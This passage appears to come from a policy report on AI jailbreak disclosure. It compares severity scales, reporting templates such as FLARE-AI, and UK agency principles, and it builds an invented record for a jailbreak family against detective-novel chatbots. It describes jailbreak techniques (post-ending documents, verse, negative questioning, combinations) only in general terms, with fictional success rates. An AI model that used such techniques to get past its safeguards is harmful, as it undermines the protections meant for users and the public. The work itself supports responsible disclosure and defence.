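| Ease of use and spread | Yes, as two axes | Yes, mainly as diffusion | No |
| Length of conversation or task | No | Yes | No |
| Variants still open after a fix | No | No | No |

These choices can produce very different ratings. Suppose a jailbreak gets one company's best model to give expert-level help on one dangerous subject, but works on no other model. Its JEF score would be at most about 3.5, because it affects one of six companies and one of 15 models, and scores zero for range. A comparable jailbreak for cyberattacks could be rated high or critical on the CJS scale. Conversely, a jailbreak that got excellent answers from every model on every subject would have a JEF score of 10 even if all the information were already online.

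The CJS scale might even rate a jailbreak lower because it also works on other models. Capability gain depends on what other available models can do. If assessors counted what those models can do when jailbroken the same way, a technique that worked on every leading model would seem to add less than one that worked on only the best. The draft compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources," which could include or exclude jailbroken models. Anthropic could avoid the problem by comparing a jailbroken model only with models whose safeguards are working.

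*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends considering transferability and patchability before releasing details of a weakness. The CJS draft scores neither, though an assessor may raise a level if no fix is likely soon. Transfer to other companies' models isn't among the listed reasons for raising a level, but the list is not exhaustive.

The larger gap is in how the scales handle variants. Suppose a company blocks the reported prompt but half of the other prompts in the family still work. If 0DIN reran only the reported prompt, it would remove that company's model from the score, even though an attacker could succeed with another variant. The CJS level might fall slightly because the attacker would need more attempts. Another company, or a government deciding whether to lift a restriction, could not learn from any of the scales that half of the family still worked.

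CNAS comes closest to addressing this, though in its process rather than its axes. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack "and its variants," then test them on models across the industry. Those tests would produce the missing numbers, but the government would still have to decide how those numbers should affect the severity rating.

### Companies that grade themselves

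Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. Resilient Cyber considered the four criteria a solid foundation but thought the companies drafting them shouldn't own them. People would reasonably question the ratings if software makers maintained the system for rating their own flaws, and the same applies to AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a related complaint that companies running bounty programs grade submissions by standards that finders often can't see.

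Critics have some reason to be suspicious of the draft. Anthropic proposed it while defending its own product, and the technique behind the dispute would probably get the lowest rating. The floor rule gives only limited protection, because the company can still choose the scores that produce the floor. The most important judgment is whether capability gain is zero, because a zero ends the scoring.

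But comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools is a sensible way to judge severity, and CNAS independently included a similar comparison. Published criteria also make a company's rating easier to challenge. An outsider who disagreed with a rating of zero could look for a task that the jailbroken model can do and other models can't. The outsider would need access to the technique, so the criteria help most when the company lets someone independent check the rating. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

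The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer that an organization with broader membership run the scale, ideally OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' control but keep them involved.

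Resilient Cyber also warned against repeating mistakes that security teams made with CVSS. Those teams often decided what to fix first from the severity score alone, though the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers more context. The CJS axes also don't record whether anyone is using a jailbreak, although Anthropic's example of the most severe kind was one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks.

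The ratings also leave out the context of a particular deployment. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. CNAS's depth axis partly covers this difference, because it measures whether a jailbreak works when the model acts as an agent, but it doesn't measure what that agent can reach. A developer usually can't know this for every customer, so businesses would have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that many would, since most never did so for CVSS.

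The main concern in the newsletter was that every company and regulator would invent a different scale. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in the July draft. A single scale from the Forum would help its members compare jailbreaks, but the members are AI companies, so the objection to companies grading themselves would still apply.

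## What a report on a jailbreak family should contain

None of the severity scales has a place for how much of a family still works after a fix, so that has to go in the report on the jailbreak or in a later update to it. Since 2024, researchers and government agencies have made several proposals for how to report AI flaws. Each has something useful for jailbreak families, but none was designed mainly for them.

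### Judging behavior against a company's own promises

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. The company states both in an expanded model card, a public document describing the model. For an image generator, the intent might be to produce pictures that are safe for children. The scope lists known problems that the company can't or won't fix within a year.

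To report a flaw, the finder submits at least one sample input, the resulting output, and an argument that the output violates the model card. The finder also identifies the company and system, and classifies the problem as one-off or systematic. If the company rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine company data too sensitive to show the finder.

Each report should therefore cover a behavior, with prompts as evidence of it. The researchers compare this with reporting problems in a spam filter. A report that one email got through is of little use, because everyone expects occasional mistakes. Even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the filter needs more training data. A report of an easy way to get emails past the filter is much more valuable. By the same reasoning, it is better to report a jailbreak technique than a prompt, although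 the proposed template has no separate field for the technique.

The proposal is weakest on jailbreaks that transfer between models. Because the finder has to argue from one company's model card, the same jailbreak could count as a flaw in Meta's Llama 2, which had a detailed card, but not in an early Mistral model with a sparse one. A finder would have to make a new case to each company, and a company could protect itself from reports by promising little in its card.

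Under the proposal, companies would keep the samples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, since a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. That would be good practice for jailbreaks too. But the companies would also add the samples to both their training and test data, so the samples could not serve as held-out variants.

### The AI flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and others, proposed a standard AI flaw report, according to Stanford HAI. The report uses common elements of software disclosure to help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. The paper also called for the Disclosure Coordination Center and for legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Appel supported the center by arguing that a flaw in one system can also exist in others with similar training data or designs.

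Longpre, Appel and others then built the FLARE-AI form. The table lists the form's main fields and what a finder would need to add for a jailbreak family. These fields may differ from those in the 2025 report.

| Fields in FLARE-AI | What the finder enters | What a report on a family would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter and time (required) | An identifier and a timestamp | Nothing |
| System (required) | The product, model and version | Results for every model tested |
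| Type of flaw and description (required) | A category and an account in the finder's own words | What all the prompts share, and where the family ends |
| Impact (required) | The kinds of harm | Which harmful requests the finder tried |
| Steps and evidence (optional) | Instructions for reproducing the flaw, files and session identifiers | Separate prompts for building a fix and for testing it |
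| Statistics (optional) | Measurements that support the claim | Success rates on held-out variants before and after a fix |
| Publication (optional) | Whether the flaw is public, or the finder plans to publish it | Each company's status and the end of the embargo |

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy, including an unwritten one. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore report a behavior or a technique without relying on a detailed model card. The sample report in their paper comes close to describing a technique. It explains how to recover part of a model's weights by combining two features that OpenAI offered to developers. The field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the description also mentions two other OpenAI models, so anyone searching by that field would miss the other two.

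FLARE-AI can send one report to several companies, but some researchers who advised on its design were unsure whether to select every affected model individually or note somewhere how widespread the flaw was. A family report needs both, because a company that reads that "most models" are vulnerable still doesn't know whether its own model is.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes a different way to distribute reports, by subscription. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3," and a government agency could subscribe to reports tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Tags for particular models would work badly for a new jailbreak family, because a company whose model nobody had tested would not receive the report. Companies should also be able to subscribe to tags for techniques.

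### The British agencies' principles

*From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, examines how far software security's methods could help with AI safeguards. It offers principles for running a reporting program but no template for a report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes the principles. Companies should define the program's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They should review their safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before opening the program. They should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that companies without mature security practices might mishandle the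 reports. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

The unit here is a safeguard bypass, which could mean one prompt or a whole technique. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the agencies' examples of bypass techniques, and one of them is jailbreaking in general, which is far broader than a family. But the advice about copying and sharing best suits a single prompt or conversation.

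The agencies left open whether organizations could work together on attacks that affect several models and programs. The following May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, took a firmer position, calling universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs." But the jailbreak that prompted the comment had worked on every request in a test, which doesn't mean it would work on other companies' models.

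### A record for an invented family

The detective-novel chatbot that revealed the culprit is a useful example of how to combine these ideas, here with invented numbers. Suppose three publishers run chatbots with this weakness or a similar design, and a developer has released an open model, Model D, for the same purpose. The finder writes 100 prompts based on the jailbreak, sends 20 to the companies and gives the other 80 to a coordinator such as CERT/CC to use as held-out variants.

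| Part of the record | Full private version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the family | The user asks for a document that a character would write after the ending, so the model needs the ending to write it | The user asks for creative writing that depends on the ending |
| What can change | The character, document, language and length; with a date before the ending, success falls from 80 to 5 percent | The wording and format can vary widely |
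| Where the family ends | Direct questions in another language belong to a different family; nobody has tested requests for a sequel | The same |
| Instances | 20 prompts | None |
| Models tested | Versions, settings, dates, number of attempts and grading rules | Models, dates and overall results, with margins of error |
| Harm | Revealed the culprit in 45 of 50 novels; exposed no customer data in 30 attempts | Reveals most endings; no sign that it exposes customer data |
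| Status | Dates of each company's notice, reply, fix and retest | The same, after the embargo |
| What is withheld | The coordinator's 80 prompts | All prompts, and the details that matter most to success |

A report should say where the family ends, because a company can't know whether it has fixed a family without knowing what belongs to it. This entry should also separate what the finder has ruled out from what nobody has tried. If someone later finds that requests for a sequel work for the same reason as the prompts already in the family, the coordinator can widen the definition and mark the earlier fixes as untested on the new part.

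The status section needs a result for each model, using the coordinator's 80 prompts.

| Model | Successes before a fix | Successes after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher A's chatbot | 64 of 80 | 8 of 80 | Partly fixed; retested on March 1 |
| Publisher B's chatbot | 48 of 80 | Not retested | Publisher has replied but announced no fix |
| Publisher C's chatbot | 0 of 80 | Not applicable | No success found as of February 1 |
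| Model D, first version | 72 of 80 | Not applicable | No fix possible for downloaded copies |

Publisher A has cut the success rate from 80 to 10 percent, which is 87.5 percent coverage. For Publisher C, "no success found" is more accurate than "not affected" because the true success rate could still be almost 4 percent at 95 percent confidence. Readers also can't mistake "no success found" for a company's own opinion, as they could with DeepSeek's "not affected" status in CERT/CC's 2025 note.

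### Why the report needs two parts

Developers need working prompts and detailed results to reproduce a jailbreak. Customers, governments and other researchers mostly need to know which products it affects, how much harm it could do and whether the fixes work. One document can't serve both groups well, because publishing the detail developers need would also give attackers working prompts.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports an overall result for each model and average results for each category of attack, but withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the particular attacks. Authorized auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence. The paper also omits each model's results for separate kinds of harm because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error for them. Anyone who publishes a jailbreak record should have reliable margins of error before suggesting that one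 company's safeguards are worse than another's.

A two-part report makes a compromise similar to the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want in nondisclosure agreements. Child-safety organizations similarly suggested to Longpre and colleagues that people who find flaws involving sexual abuse material send the evidence to the proper authorities and a cleaned-up report to FLARE-AI, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

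The MLCommons team recommends telling developers the general cause of a failure but withholding the test prompts. A jailbreak report should include some prompts, because a company that can't reproduce an attack may dismiss it. It is better to give some of the prompts to the companies and the rest to a coordinator, so that the companies have enough to build a fix but can't train on the prompts that will test it. If the coordinator later shows Publisher A the eight prompts that still work, the coordinator has to write replacements for the next test.

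A two-part report leaves some problems unsolved. Any accurate public description of adversarial poetry would reveal the technique, and a vague one would protect people only until someone guessed what it meant. In such cases, the finder could first publish only the names of the affected products, the likely harm and the date when a fuller description will appear. Public readers also have to trust results they can't reproduce. Giving independent reviewers access would help, provided the companies don't choose all of them.

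### Combinations, missing fixes and open models

The MLCommons team assigns each attack to one category by its main mechanism. That scheme doesn't work well for a jailbreak that combines several techniques, as Barton-Cooper's template did.

Suppose Publisher C's chatbot keeps the culprit secret when a reader asks for a document written after the ending or asks a question in verse, but reveals the culprit when a reader asks for such a document in verse. The combination then needs its own record, because Publisher C would conclude from the records for the two families that it had no problem. The new record should refer to both families and give the success rate with each technique removed. If the document had already worked on its own, a note in the existing record would be enough. This rule would avoid a new record for every pair of techniques that someone combines.

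The second hard case is a family that nobody knows how to fix. Under *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a company could list such a family among its known problems, which would put further reports out of scope. Listing the problem publicly is honest, but excluding new reports would be a mistake because the family may become more dangerous as the model improves. The proposal partly addresses such exclusions for common uses that the model card doesn't cover, by letting the independent panel recommend publishing a serious problem even though it is out of scope. The panel could have the same power over jailbreaks that have no fix.

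The record would give the status as "no fix known," with the date of the next test and any interim measures to reduce the danger, such as monitoring for repeated attempts. The embargo would also need a fixed end date. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* cites Google researchers who told OpenAI how to extract training data from ChatGPT and published after 90 days, a standard period in software security.

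A single status for each company is misleading when models are open, because people keep using copies they have already downloaded. Suppose the developer of Model D releases a second version that reveals the culprit in response to only 4 of the 80 prompts. The record should add that version and keep the first version's result of 72. A company that hosts the first version behind its own filter would need a separate entry.

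People also retrain open models, and *Policy Pulse* warns that vulnerability programs now have to take these uncontrolled versions into account. No finder could test them all. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through retraining. For now, a record can name the original model and include a warning that versions based on it may have the same weakness.

### Workload, false generality and leaks

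Finders who advised on FLARE-AI worried that a long form would discourage people from reporting flaws, while the companies that receive reports wanted more detail. A record with 100 prompts and tests on four models takes much more work than filling in six required fields, and most finders couldn't complete one. A first report could therefore contain just a definition, a few prompts and results from one model. Peng and colleagues showed that a language model can generate many more variants from very few examples. The coordinator can then test those variants on other companies' models.

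This moves much of the work to coordinators and companies. The NCSC and AISI already warn that sorting and managing reports can take considerable resources. Family records would save some of that effort, because a company could add a new wording to an existing record instead of handling it as a new flaw. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested detecting them by meaning instead of exact wording. Such software might still miss the connection between the two versions of negative questioning, which share few words, so a person would have to check some of the matches.

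A finder may also claim to have discovered a family after finding only a few similar prompts. A company could then waste time on the supposed family or receive undeserved credit for fixing it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* would let a company reject a report for relying on biased samples, subject to appeal. Its researchers tried the process in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants had to support their reports with statistics instead of single examples.

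The coordinator can test the definition of a jailbreak family by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the finder's prompts and asking for 20 new ones. If those rarely work on a model where the originals usually did, the definition is too broad or leaves out something important. The finder should also label any explanation of why the jailbreaks work as a guess. Academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that outsiders often can't know whether a flaw comes from a model's training data, its system prompt or something else.

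The most serious objection to a full private record is that it could leak. It would be more useful to an attacker than a single prompt, because it explains the technique, gives working examples and shows which companies are still exposed. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, and its planned access controls would give developers full technical details but give incident databases only public information.

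Those controls won't help if a finder shares the wrong file. One of FLARE-AI's two download formats includes a complete copy of the original report alongside the organized fields, so anyone making a public version by deleting the sensitive fields would have to delete that copy too.

Finders can limit the damage from a leak by sending each company only its own results and leaving the comparison between companies with the coordinator. For a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon, even 20 prompts may be too many to send at first. The finder could begin with a general description and send one or two prompts once the company has provided a secure channel. If a company offers only an ordinary email address, the first message should contain no working prompts.
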